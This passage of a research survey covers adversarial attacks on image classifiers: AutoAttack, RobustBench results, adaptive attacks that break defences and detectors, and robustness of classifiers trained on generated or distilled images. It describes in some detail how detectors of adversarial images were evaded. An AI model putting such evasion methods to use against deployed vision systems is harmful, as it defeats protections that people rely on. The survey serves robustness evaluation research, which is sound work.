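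AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a classifier that meets the rules, so it issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues added this warning because Square Attack lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all by more than 10 points. Square Attack is random, so they ran it 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

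### Entries that later fell

RobustBench lists the lowest known accuracy of each entry next to its accuracy under AutoAttack. In April 2026, it had 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two figures were the same for 83 entries and differed by at most 0.13 points for another eleven. The lowest known accuracy was 0.37 points below AutoAttack's figure for one entry and much further below it for the remaining four. Three of these four add a component to an existing robust classifier, so the table also gives that classifier's lowest known accuracy.

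| Entry | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Classifier without the addition | Attack that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | Perturbations made on the original classifier |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | – | 30 runs of Square Attack |

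MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features around their average. This resembles rounding and can block part of the gradient, which would explain why BPDA helped. The neural ODE layer computes its output by solving a differential equation. Perturbations made against the classifier without this layer also fooled the full classifier, often where AutoAttack had failed.

Under AutoAttack, each of the three additions appeared to make the classifier it was added to more robust, by 1.0 to 4.7 points. After the corrections, all three versions score lower than the originals. The originals' scores are also upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that the additions do harm, but it removes the evidence that they help. RobustBench marks the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all entries as potentially unreliable, but not the two MeanSparse entries. The warning is based on comparing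 Square Attack with the gradient attacks, so it cannot reveal a weakness that all of them miss.

The 83 unchanged entries are also weaker evidence than they seem. Their figures may match because AutoAttack's estimates were close to the true robustness, or because nobody has submitted a better attack.

### Letting an algorithm choose the attacks

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice with a method called AutoAE. Starting with an empty set, it repeatedly adds the attack, and the number of steps t for that attack, with the highest value of

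(increase in the share of images fooled) / t.

Suppose attack P fools a classifier on 40% of images in 100 steps, and attack Q on 50% in 200 steps. AutoAE picks P first because it gains 0.4 percentage points per step, against 0.25 for Q. If Q would then fool the classifier on only another 15% of images, its gain drops to 0.075 points per step. Attack R may be weak on its own, but if it would fool the classifier on another 12% of images in 50 steps, it gains 0.24 points per step and AutoAE picks it next. The rule therefore favours attacks that work on images the earlier attacks missed.

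Liu and colleagues proved that the resulting set fools the classifier on at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best possible set with the same number of steps. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack never adds more fooled images to a set than to a smaller set contained in it. The comparison is only with other combinations of the candidate attacks, on the classifier and images used to build the set, so the guarantee doesn't cover perturbations that every candidate misses.

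They built one AutoAE set for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using two older adversarially trained classifiers and at most 1,000 steps in total. They ran these sets unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. Compared with AutoAttack and another automatically built set, AutoAE gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on all but one defence. On 29 defences, the accuracy was lower than any figure then known, but 22 of those improvements were smaller than 0.1 points, and the largest was 3.3. AutoAttack had already found nearly everything this better-chosen set could find on these defences, most of which use some form of adversarial training.

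One of Liu and colleagues' results is hard to believe. They built another set of attacks specifically for the defence that then led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and reported an accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 66.5% under their general set. The new set contained only familiar attacks, and close relatives of them had barely changed the figure before. An error seems more likely than a 20-point weakness that similar attacks had repeatedly missed. RobustBench also still listed 66.56% in April 2026, but it doesn't include every lower result. For another defence it still gave 59.64%, although Liu and colleagues had reported 59.18% in their main test.

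### The same attack in different software

The same attack can be implemented in different ways, so its name doesn't fully determine what a tester runs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. Each implementation was limited to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier per image.

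To score an attack over many budgets at once, they plotted the classifier's accuracy against ε and measured the area A under the curve. They also computed the area A* for an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation found for each image. If A₀ is the area when no perturbation ever succeeds, the score is

(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*).

With A₀ = 10, A* = 4 and A = 5.5, for example, an attack scores 75%.

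On CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured in ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes), the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. By default, ART restarts the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the limit of 2,000 runs before the attack could try smaller budgets. Part of the gap therefore comes from that limit, and a tester with more computing time might see a smaller gap.

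On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the inventors' code for Auto-PGD scored only 39%, while a library that used the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A report that a classifier "withstood Auto-PGD" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the software and settings.

No attack scored 100%, even with the best implementation, which supports combining attacks. But the scores are measured only against perturbations that these gradient-based implementations found, so an attack with a perfect score could still miss smaller ones that only a different kind of search would find.

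### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attacker studies the defence before choosing an attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tests thirteen defences this way. The developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, often by reusing one that had broken an earlier defence. The paper's attacks still greatly reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, using only known techniques. For each defence, the researchers read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attack had failed, tested the guess, and changed the attack based on the result.

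The k-winners-take-all defense was designed to make gradients useless. Even a tiny change to the image can change which values in a layer are the largest, which makes the output jump. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had a reported accuracy of 50.0% against attacks with 20 to 40 steps and perturbations transferred from other networks.

The researchers first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly and the attack succeed seemingly by chance. They then plotted the loss very close to an image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient gives the slope only of the stretch where it is computed, so at each step they estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random perturbations around the image. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%. RobustBench reports a higher accuracy of 7.4%, but for a different network.

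To break some defences, an attack needs a different goal as well as a better search. One detector rejects an image if adding random noise changes the classifier's raw scores in an unusual way. It can catch images made by PGD because the classifier labels them with suspiciously high confidence. It can also catch images from attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, because these are so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their label.

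The researchers instead took an ordinary image xₜ from another class and perturbed x until its raw scores matched:

minimise over x′ within the budget: ‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖₂².

The perturbed image then gets the wrong label with ordinary confidence. The detector's developers had reported that it caught 71% of attacks, but it caught only 17% of these images. When the researchers also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier. The developers had tried the same averaging, but with PGD's usual loss. AutoAttack doesn't apply directly to such a detector, because it searches only for wrong labels and ignores whether images are rejected.

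A simple attack can break a complicated defence. The developers of another detector had tested it with an attack that combined four losses, which are hard to optimise together. The researchers instead found a perturbed image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point that passed the detector's checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

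### Choosing between a fixed set and an adaptive attack

A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, because everyone runs the same procedure, and it takes fairly little computation. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image. The adaptive attack on k-winners-take-all used two million random perturbations per image, and the researchers also spent time analysing the defence. Adaptive results also depend on the attacker's skill. If two defences score 50% and 40% under different adaptive attacks, the second may be weaker, or it may have been attacked more skilfully.

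But because AutoAttack is public and unchanging, a developer who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score may unintentionally choose the one whose weaknesses AutoAttack's four attacks are worst at finding. *On Adaptive Attacks* gives an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This applies to a fixed set of attacks too. The paper therefore advises developers to concentrate on adaptive attacks and move other results to an appendix. Croce and colleagues keep AutoAttack as the common baseline and invite outsiders to submit adaptive results.

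Judging by the leaderboard, the choice of attacks should depend on the defence. For ordinary networks with adversarial training, further attacks have mostly changed AutoAttack's figure by a few hundredths of a point. For the entries with an unusual component, they lowered it by 2 to 11 points. AutoAttack is therefore a good first test for any classifier that meets RobustBench's rules, and adaptive attacks are most worthwhile when a defence changes how the network computes its answer.

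An adaptive attack also gives only an upper bound, and the attacker has to decide when to stop. For one of the thirteen defences, the researchers reduced a classifier's accuracy from 55% to 37% but could not get it to zero. They judged that a much better attack was unlikely, because the defence was simple and adding steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. This reasoning would have failed for the MeanSparse entries if the tester had only added steps to an attack whose gradients were partly blocked.

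## Are classifiers trained only on generated images easier to fool?

Someone who lacks labelled photographs can train a classifier entirely on generated images and then use it to sort real photographs. Given the word "tench", a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion produces pictures of that fish, and the prompt serves as the label. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks fool these classifiers more easily than ones trained on photographs.

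### Thirteen models, two attacks

They compared four models trained on generated images with nine baselines trained on real ones. Other teams had already trained all thirteen, apart from a final layer that some of them needed. The models are of three types:

- **Supervised classifiers** learn from labelled images. SynResNet50 and SynViT-B trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion, and their five baselines on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.
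- **Self-supervised models** learn from images without labels. SynCLR trained on 600 million generated images. A model of this type needs a final layer that turns its features into labels, and Singh and colleagues trained that layer on real ImageNet photographs, even for SynCLR.
- **CLIP-type models** learn to match images with captions, and classify an image by comparing it with the class names. SynCLIP trained on 371 million generated images, and its baseline, CLIP, on 400 million real ones.

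Both attacks, FGSM and PGD with 20 steps, had full access to the models. The perturbation budget was 1/255, a quarter of RobustBench's budget for ImageNet and the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column divides accuracy under PGD by clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images).

| Model | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD ÷ clean |
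|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Real | 80.12 | 26.95 | 16.71 | 20.9% |
| SynResNet50 | Generated | 42.89 | 2.12 | 1.27 | 3.0% |
| ViT-B | Real | 76.78 | 27.39 | 20.45 | 26.6% |
| SynViT-B | Generated | 50.96 | 8.84 | 5.06 | 9.9% |
| Swin-B | Real | 83.08 | 48.59 | 23.71 | 28.5% |
| ConvNeXt | Real | 85.52 | 42.19 | 17.51 | 20.5% |
| DeiT | Real | 84.59 | 53.22 | 35.51 | 42.0% |
| MAE | Real | 67.59 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 2.0% |
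| DINOv2 | Real | 84.49 | 19.10 | 18.71 | 22.1% |
| MoCo v3 | Real | 76.66 | 13.21 | 9.11 | 11.9% |
| SynCLR | Generated | 80.46 | 7.31 | 6.18 | 7.7% |
| CLIP | Real | 68.27 | 8.75 | 6.31 | 9.2% |
| SynCLIP | Generated | 55.11 | 2.40 | 2.02 | 3.7% |

All four models trained on generated images are fragile. PGD reduced their accuracy to between 1% and 6% at a perturbation budget too small to visibly change the photograph, and a better attack could only lower these figures. The supervised models and SynCLIP did worse than every baseline of their type under both attacks. SynCLR did worse than DINOv2 and MoCo v3 but better than MAE.

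### What PGD changed

Testing with FGSM alone would have led to the same conclusion about generated images but a different ranking of the baselines. ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT-B under FGSM (42.19% against 27.39%) but less accurate under PGD (17.51% against 20.45%). DINOv2 went from 23 points behind ConvNeXt under FGSM to one point ahead under PGD. Accuracy was about 25 points lower under PGD than under FGSM for ConvNeXt and Swin-B, but only 0.4 points lower for DINOv2. Because the difference varied so much between models, a tester who had run only FGSM could not have corrected for it.

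On MAE, PGD was a weaker attack than FGSM, leaving 1.34% accuracy where FGSM left 0.67%. By the usual checks, this is a sign that PGD may not have converged on this model. Singh and colleagues don't report its step size. Steps smaller than a twentieth of the budget could not reach the edge of the allowed set in 20 steps, and steps larger than twice the budget would move pixels from one edge to the other each time. The same settings may also have weakened PGD on other models, where this warning sign did not appear.

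MAE was trained on real photographs, yet it is less accurate under FGSM than any model trained on generated images. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the training method and the amount of data also affect robustness.

### What the ratio hides

Before any attack, SynResNet50 classified about half as many images correctly as ResNet50, so an attack had fewer correct answers to change. To account for this, Singh and colleagues compare models by the share of their original accuracy that remains under attack, which they calculate for both PGD (last column) and FGSM. Under PGD, ResNet50 kept 21% of its accuracy and SynResNet50 kept 3%.

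A bad classifier can have a high ratio. If there are 1,000 equally common labels, a classifier that gives every image the same label is right 0.1% of the time with or without an attack, so its ratio is 100%. The table contains a milder case, in which SynViT-B has a higher ratio than CLIP but labels fewer perturbed images correctly.

Dividing by clean accuracy also doesn't remove the effect of clean accuracy. A less accurate classifier tends to be less sure of the images it gets right, so a smaller change in its scores is enough to make it wrong. For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, let the margin be the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score, which is negative when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the margins of all test images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and PGD lowers every margin by the same amount. ResNet50's clean accuracy then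 corresponds to an average margin of 0.85, and PGD has to lower the margins by 1.81 to reduce accuracy to 16.71%.

If the attack's effect stays at 1.81 but the average margin falls to −0.18, which gives SynResNet50's clean accuracy of 42.89%, PGD would leave 2.3% accuracy, a ratio of about 5%. Lower clean accuracy alone would therefore reduce the ratio from 21% to 5%, and the measured ratio was 3%. The same calculation predicts 6.3% accuracy under PGD for SynViT-B, based on ViT-B, and 3.0% for SynCLIP, based on CLIP. The measured values were 5.1% and 2.0%. Real margins may not follow a bell curve, so this doesn't establish that lower clean accuracy explains the gap. But it could account for most of the gap even if training on generated images had not made the classifiers more sensitive to perturbations.

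### Is the generated data to blame?

The models differ in more than clean accuracy. SynResNet50 and ResNet50 share a network design and a training set size, but different teams trained them. The paper gives the size of SynViT-B's training set as about 1 million images in one place and 16 million in another. SynViT-B's results match those of the 16-million version in a later table, so it probably had about thirteen times as much training data as ViT-B. All the models were tested on real photographs, but SynResNet50, SynViT-B and SynCLIP had never trained on any, so their test images differed in kind from their training images even before the attack.

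A further experiment with CLIP-type models, all trained by one team on sets of 64 to 371 million images, gives a better comparison. The model trained on 64 million real images and the one trained on 371 million generated images both had a clean accuracy of 55%. Under FGSM, the first kept 9% of that accuracy and the second kept 4%, so low clean accuracy is probably not the whole explanation.

This is the paper's best evidence that something about generated training data makes a model easier to fool, though it rests on the weaker of the two attacks. A language model wrote the captions for the generated set, so the captions differed as well as the images. However, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that generated images help when a classifier also trains on perturbed images.

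### Mixing real and generated images

Singh and colleagues report that training on a mixture of real and generated images makes models more robust. Against adversarial perturbations, however, the mixture did only about as well as real images alone. With 371 million training images, the FGSM ratio was 0.12 for real images, 0.04 for generated ones and 0.12 for the mixture. With 128 million, the mixture was ahead of real images by 0.08 to 0.07, too small a difference to mean much. They did not run PGD in this comparison.

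A tie between the mixed and all-real training sets could still be useful, because the mixed set had the same total number of images but fewer photographs. Mixing also improved some of the paper's other measures, such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Adding a descriptive caption to each class name in the prompts raised SynViT-B's clean accuracy from 51% to 60% when it was trained on 16 million images, but its FGSM ratio stayed at 0.17. Singh and colleagues call such prompts much better for robustness, which is true on several of their measures but not on this one.

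### Newer image generators

Nobody seems to have directly replicated these attack tests in 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026), measures clean accuracy. It used thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training sets of 100,000 images, covering 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 labelled 73.0% of real test images correctly when trained on real photographs, 45.5% when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 9.9% when trained on images from the much newer Qwen-Image.

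Newer generators follow prompts better and produce more attractive pictures, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that these pictures are less varied and match the textures and fine detail of real photographs less well. Detailed captions improved the results, but the team wrote them from real photographs, which someone without photographs could not do.

Repeating the attack tests with a newer generator would therefore widen the gap in clean accuracy. A classifier with 9.9% clean accuracy cannot have a robust accuracy above 9.9%, however insensitive it is to perturbations. A fair test would need to match clean accuracy first, for example by training the real-image baseline on fewer photographs.

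### Distilled datasets under more attacks

Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few artificial images per class, chosen so that a classifier trained on them still does reasonably well. Most methods optimise these images directly, but one called D4M generates them with a diffusion model. Researchers again train the classifiers on artificial images and test them on real ones, but here they have used more than two attacks.

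*DD-RobustBench* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested nine distillation methods with six attacks, including AutoAttack. The table compares classifiers trained on all the real images with those trained on 50 distilled images per class, under attacks with a budget of 2/255. The distilled images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, come from D4M. Those for ImageNet come from SRe2L, a method that optimises images directly.

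| Test set | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Real | 69.76 | 7.11 | 2.65 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | Distilled | 46.13 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Real | 55.74 | 3.07 | 3.98 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Distilled | 51.10 | 5.17 | 3.14 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Real | 84.45 | 21.26 | 14.92 | 12.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled | 69.81 | 27.13 | 23.08 | 21.77 |

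On ImageNet, the classifier trained on real images appears more robust under FGSM and PGD, much as in the results of Singh and colleagues. AutoAttack removes the difference by reducing both classifiers' accuracy to almost zero. On CIFAR-100, the classifier trained on real images is more robust under PGD, but the one trained on distilled images is more robust under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on distilled images is more robust under all three attacks, even though it has lower clean accuracy.

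As with MAE, PGD was less effective than FGSM against the CIFAR-100 classifier trained on real images, which is a warning sign. Here, AutoAttack confirms that PGD greatly overstated the classifier's robustness. Wu and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of size 2/255, so each step was as large as the whole perturbation budget, which may be why PGD searched badly.

Distilled images reportedly make classifiers more robust in general, but D4M also comes with its own training procedure, which may explain some of the improvement.

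The budget can change the ranking too. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack at several budgets against a classifier trained on all the real images and one trained on 50 distilled images per class:

| Budget | Real | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 86.4 | 67.6 |
| 1/255 | 53.4 | 39.4 |
| 2/255 | 17.6 | 18.0 |
| 3/255 | 3.8 | 8.2 |

With a perturbation budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, so a very small budget tends to favour the more accurate classifier. At 1/255, training on real images gave robust accuracy 14 points higher than training on generated images, but by 3/255 it gave lower robust accuracy. The results of Singh and colleagues are all at 1/255, so they can't be used to rank the same models at 4/255.

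The choice of robustness measure can also affect which classifier looks more robust. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BEARD*, tested six distillation methods with five kinds of attack, mostly at 8/255. They define an attack's success rate as the share of all test images that the classifier gets right before the attack and wrong after it. If an attack fools two classifiers on every image, both have a robust accuracy of zero. But if their clean accuracies are 30% and 70%, the attack's success rates are also 30% and 70%, so the less accurate classifier looks more robust.

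Zhou and colleagues also average the success rates over attacks instead of keeping the worst result for each image, and combine that average with a score for how long the attacks took. On their CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the DSA method resisted attacks best of the top three but ranked third because attacks on it ran faster.

They report that distilling more images per class makes classifiers less robust. Their definition of success may produce part of this effect, because more images also raise clean accuracy. It probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since Wu and colleagues found a similar decline in plain accuracy under AutoAttack. With one distillation method on CIFAR-10, increasing the images per class from 1 to 50 raised clean accuracy from 46% to 70% but lowered accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 3.9% to 1.3%.

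Some newer methods distil images specifically to make classifiers robust. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes C²R, which concentrates on the images closest to being misclassified under attack. The paper compares it with D4M and with ROME, another robustness method. With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, all three give a clean accuracy of about 48%, so unequal clean accuracy cannot explain the differences under attack. At 2/255, accuracy under PGD was 29.1% for C²R, 24.0% for ROME and 20.1% for D4M. Under AutoAttack, it was 19.0%, 16.1% and 18.5%. C²R's lead over D4M shrank from 9 points to about half a point, and ROME fell from second place to last. The paper's main results already contained a sign that its PGD accuracies were too high, because PGD fooled the C²R classifier slightly less often than FGSM did.

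## Does adversarial training on generated images give real robustness?

The fragile classifiers that Singh and colleagues tested were trained only on unperturbed images. Adversarial training perturbs every image before the classifier learns from it, and generated images have proved very useful for this. In April 2026, the top ten RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 all relied on a classifier trained this way on at least 20 million generated images.

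### Training against an attack

An attacker holds the classifier's weights θ fixed and looks for the perturbation with the highest loss. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep this highest loss low:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current classifier and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. For the next batch, PGD attacks the updated classifier.

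The three-pixel classifier's score, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, is 0.5 for the cat image (0.5, 0.4, 0.7), and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower it by 0.6, to −0.1, which changes the label. The score x₃ − x₂ is lower for this image, at 0.3, but the attacker can reduce it by only 0.2, to 0.1, so the label stays "cat". On this image, the first set of weights would have the lower loss in ordinary training, and the second would have the lower loss in adversarial training.

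The inner attack requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues count the equivalent of 27 forward passes through the network for each training image, compared with about three in ordinary training. Their loss, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss if the classifier's predictions for the clean and perturbed images differ.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained classifiers get worse at resisting attacks on test images if training continues too long, whereas ordinary classifiers usually keep improving on test images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. By the end of training, it had fallen to 48.6%. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 37.3%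 to 14.5%. The loss on perturbed training images kept falling, so the classifier was still learning to resist attacks on the images it was trained on.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. With it, plain adversarial training matched the 56.6% then reported for TRADES, which means much of the apparent progress in training methods came from choosing when to stop. Rice and colleagues picked the best point using the test images, which makes the peak look slightly too good, but the decline is real. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, chose the best point on separate images and still saw accuracy under AutoAttack fall from 54.4% to 45.3%.

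One widely held explanation is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that even for simple data, learning to classify robustly can take far more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs. The gap does not depend on the training method or the type of model.

More training data reduces the errors in a classifier's weights, and a rough calculation suggests why this matters much more under attack than under random noise. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has learned each of its 3,072 weights with a random error of 0.01. If random noise changes every colour value by 8/255, the errors mostly cancel and shift the score by about 0.017. An attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all the errors add up, which shifts the score by 0.96, about 55 times as much.

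### How can a generator add anything?

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. It is not obvious that the output of a generator trained only on those images could make up for the shortage.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) first trained a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 images. They then generated a million new images, labelled them with the ordinary classifier, and trained a robust classifier on a mixture of real and generated images. The ordinary classifier is easy to fool, but that doesn't matter because nobody attacks it while it labels the images. It doesn't have to be very accurate either. With a labeller that was right only 74% of the time, a mid-sized network still reached a robust accuracy of 58.2%, compared with about 54.4% without generated images.

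They argue that extra images help if the images are varied and complement the training set. Standard methods such as blending two training images produce pictures close to the originals. To test the idea with very poor images, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled from it, which produced coloured blurs. The table shows the robust accuracy of the same network with a million extra images from different sources, each mixed with real images in the best proportion they found. A lower FID means the images are statistically closer to real ones.

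| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE, a deep VAE | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN, a GAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2, a GAN | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.2 | 60.7% |

The first figure is an average over ten training runs, which varied by about 0.4 points. The gain from the blurs could therefore be partly due to chance, but the gain from the diffusion model is too large for that. Gowal and colleagues explain the gain from the blurs by proving that a classifier of unlimited size needs only correctly labelled images that cover every region where real images occur, however rarely. A classifier of limited size also needs the generated images to be distributed like the real ones.

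StyleGAN2 has a better FID than the diffusion model but helps less, so FID is an imperfect guide. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) look for a better one. They measure a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. They then prove that

| robustness on generated images − robustness on real images | ≤ W,

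where W is the average distance by which someone would have to move the generated images of each class to turn them into the real ones. If a classifier's robustness on generated images is 0.6 and W is 0.2, its robustness on real images is at least 0.4. The bound is useful only if W is small, and W is hard to compute for images.

As a substitute, Sehwag and colleagues train a second network to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker perturbs both. If small perturbations make the two kinds indistinguishable, the generated images are close to real ones in the sense that matters for robustness. Ranking seven generators by this measure gave the same order as ranking them by the robust accuracy of classifiers trained only on their images, while ranking them by FID did not.

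### From 10 million images to 300 million

The table tracks the best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the networks are Wide ResNets, and the two numbers in each name give the network's depth and width. The baseline is the best earlier result that Gowal and colleagues cite for training on the 50,000 real images alone.

| Work | Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
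| Baseline | None | 70-16 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Sehwag and colleagues (2021) | 10 million | 34-10 | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 100 million | 70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 50 million | 70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million | 94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Sehwag and colleagues used a much smaller network than the others. The same network reached 53.1% without generated images, so their gain was 7.5 points. When the images came from a StyleGAN instead of a diffusion model, the network reached 52.5%, slightly less than with no generated images.

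Wang and colleagues used almost the same training procedure as earlier work but with a newer diffusion model, EDM. Training on a million of its images gave a mid-sized network 63.4% robust accuracy, which had previously required 100 million images from the older model and five times as many training passes. Image quality can also be too low to help much. When they cut EDM's sampling from 20 steps to five, the FID rose from 1.8 to 35.5 and robust accuracy fell to 57.8%.

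They also varied the number of generated images while keeping computation fixed. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point in training and at the end.

| Generated images | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
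| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 generated images, and adding more helps little at this length of training. The extra images help more when training is longer. With 20 million images, training six times as long raised accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%, whereas without generated images, training twice as long didn't help.

The gains are smaller or less certain on other datasets. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the 42.7% that Wang and colleagues reached in 2023 was still the top score on RobustBench in April 2026.

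### Training method and data source

Most of these classifiers were also trained on real photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on one real image for every seven generated ones, but they trained another entirely on generated images. It reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% clean accuracy, more than the best earlier classifier, which had used real images as well as generated ones.

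By contrast, RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained classifier, trained on real photographs, that has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at the same budget. The models that Singh and colleagues tested were trained on generated images and were also easy to fool. Ordinary training therefore gives a fragile classifier with either kind of image, so such tests don't show that generated images are bad for robustness.

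The choice of generator still matters when training is adversarial. Sehwag and colleagues trained the same small network, ResNet-18, on a million images from each of seven generators, without any real images. Robust accuracy on real test images was 53.1% with images from the diffusion model and between 32.4% and 45.0% with images from the six GANs. The same network trained on the 50,000 real images reached 48.7%, which is lower than with the diffusion model but higher than with any of the GANs.

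The CIFAR-10 classifiers trained entirely on generated images still depended on photographs, because the diffusion models had learned from CIFAR-10's training images, which look very much like its test images. The text-to-image models behind Singh and colleagues' classifiers had not learned from ImageNet in this way, so part of the contrast may come from how well the generated images match the test set.

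### One attack is nearly enough here

For most of their experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues used a test that takes less compute than AutoAttack, 40 steps of PGD on a loss that compares the raw scores of the labels. They report that it typically gives an accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues with different numbers of images, the gap at the end of training was similar, between 0.7 and 1.5 points for all ten classifiers, and the two tests ranked the classifiers in the same order except for one nearly tied pair.

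Even the same paper has exceptions. In the experiments on image quality, one classifier's gap is 3.4 points, which is far from its neighbours' gaps and may be a misprint. For the two classifiers trained on the worst images, accuracy was 0.5 and 0.3 points lower under PGD than under AutoAttack. If those figures are right, AutoAttack missed some perturbations that a single attack found.

The close agreement makes gradient masking unlikely, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. No one has since lowered the leading score, which RobustBench lists as 73.71% for both AutoAttack accuracy and lowest known accuracy, and the score of Gowal and colleagues' best model has fallen by only 0.01 points. A developer comparing versions of one adversarially trained network could reasonably use this PGD attack alone and run AutoAttack only for the final figure. The agreement is little evidence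 about defences with an unusual component, such as MeanSparse.

### The latest results

In the April 2026 snapshot of RobustBench, the 300-million-image classifier was still first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The best entry without generated images used extra real photographs and reached 66.56%. The best entry for which the leaderboard lists neither reached 58.09%.

A newer approach also uses what a diffusion model has learned internally. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a term to the adversarial training loss:

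total loss = adversarial loss − λ · similarity( p(h(x + δ)), d(xₜ) ).

Here h(x + δ) is the classifier's internal features for the perturbed image, and d(xₜ) is those of a frozen diffusion model given a noised copy of the clean image. The small network p maps one kind of feature to the other, and λ sets the weight of the term. The term trains the classifier to represent a perturbed image much as the diffusion model represents the clean one. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

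With 50 million generated images, the added term raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03% and its clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. The leading model has higher robust accuracy, at 73.71%, but lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the term raised robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4% for one network and from 54.9% to 55.5% for another.

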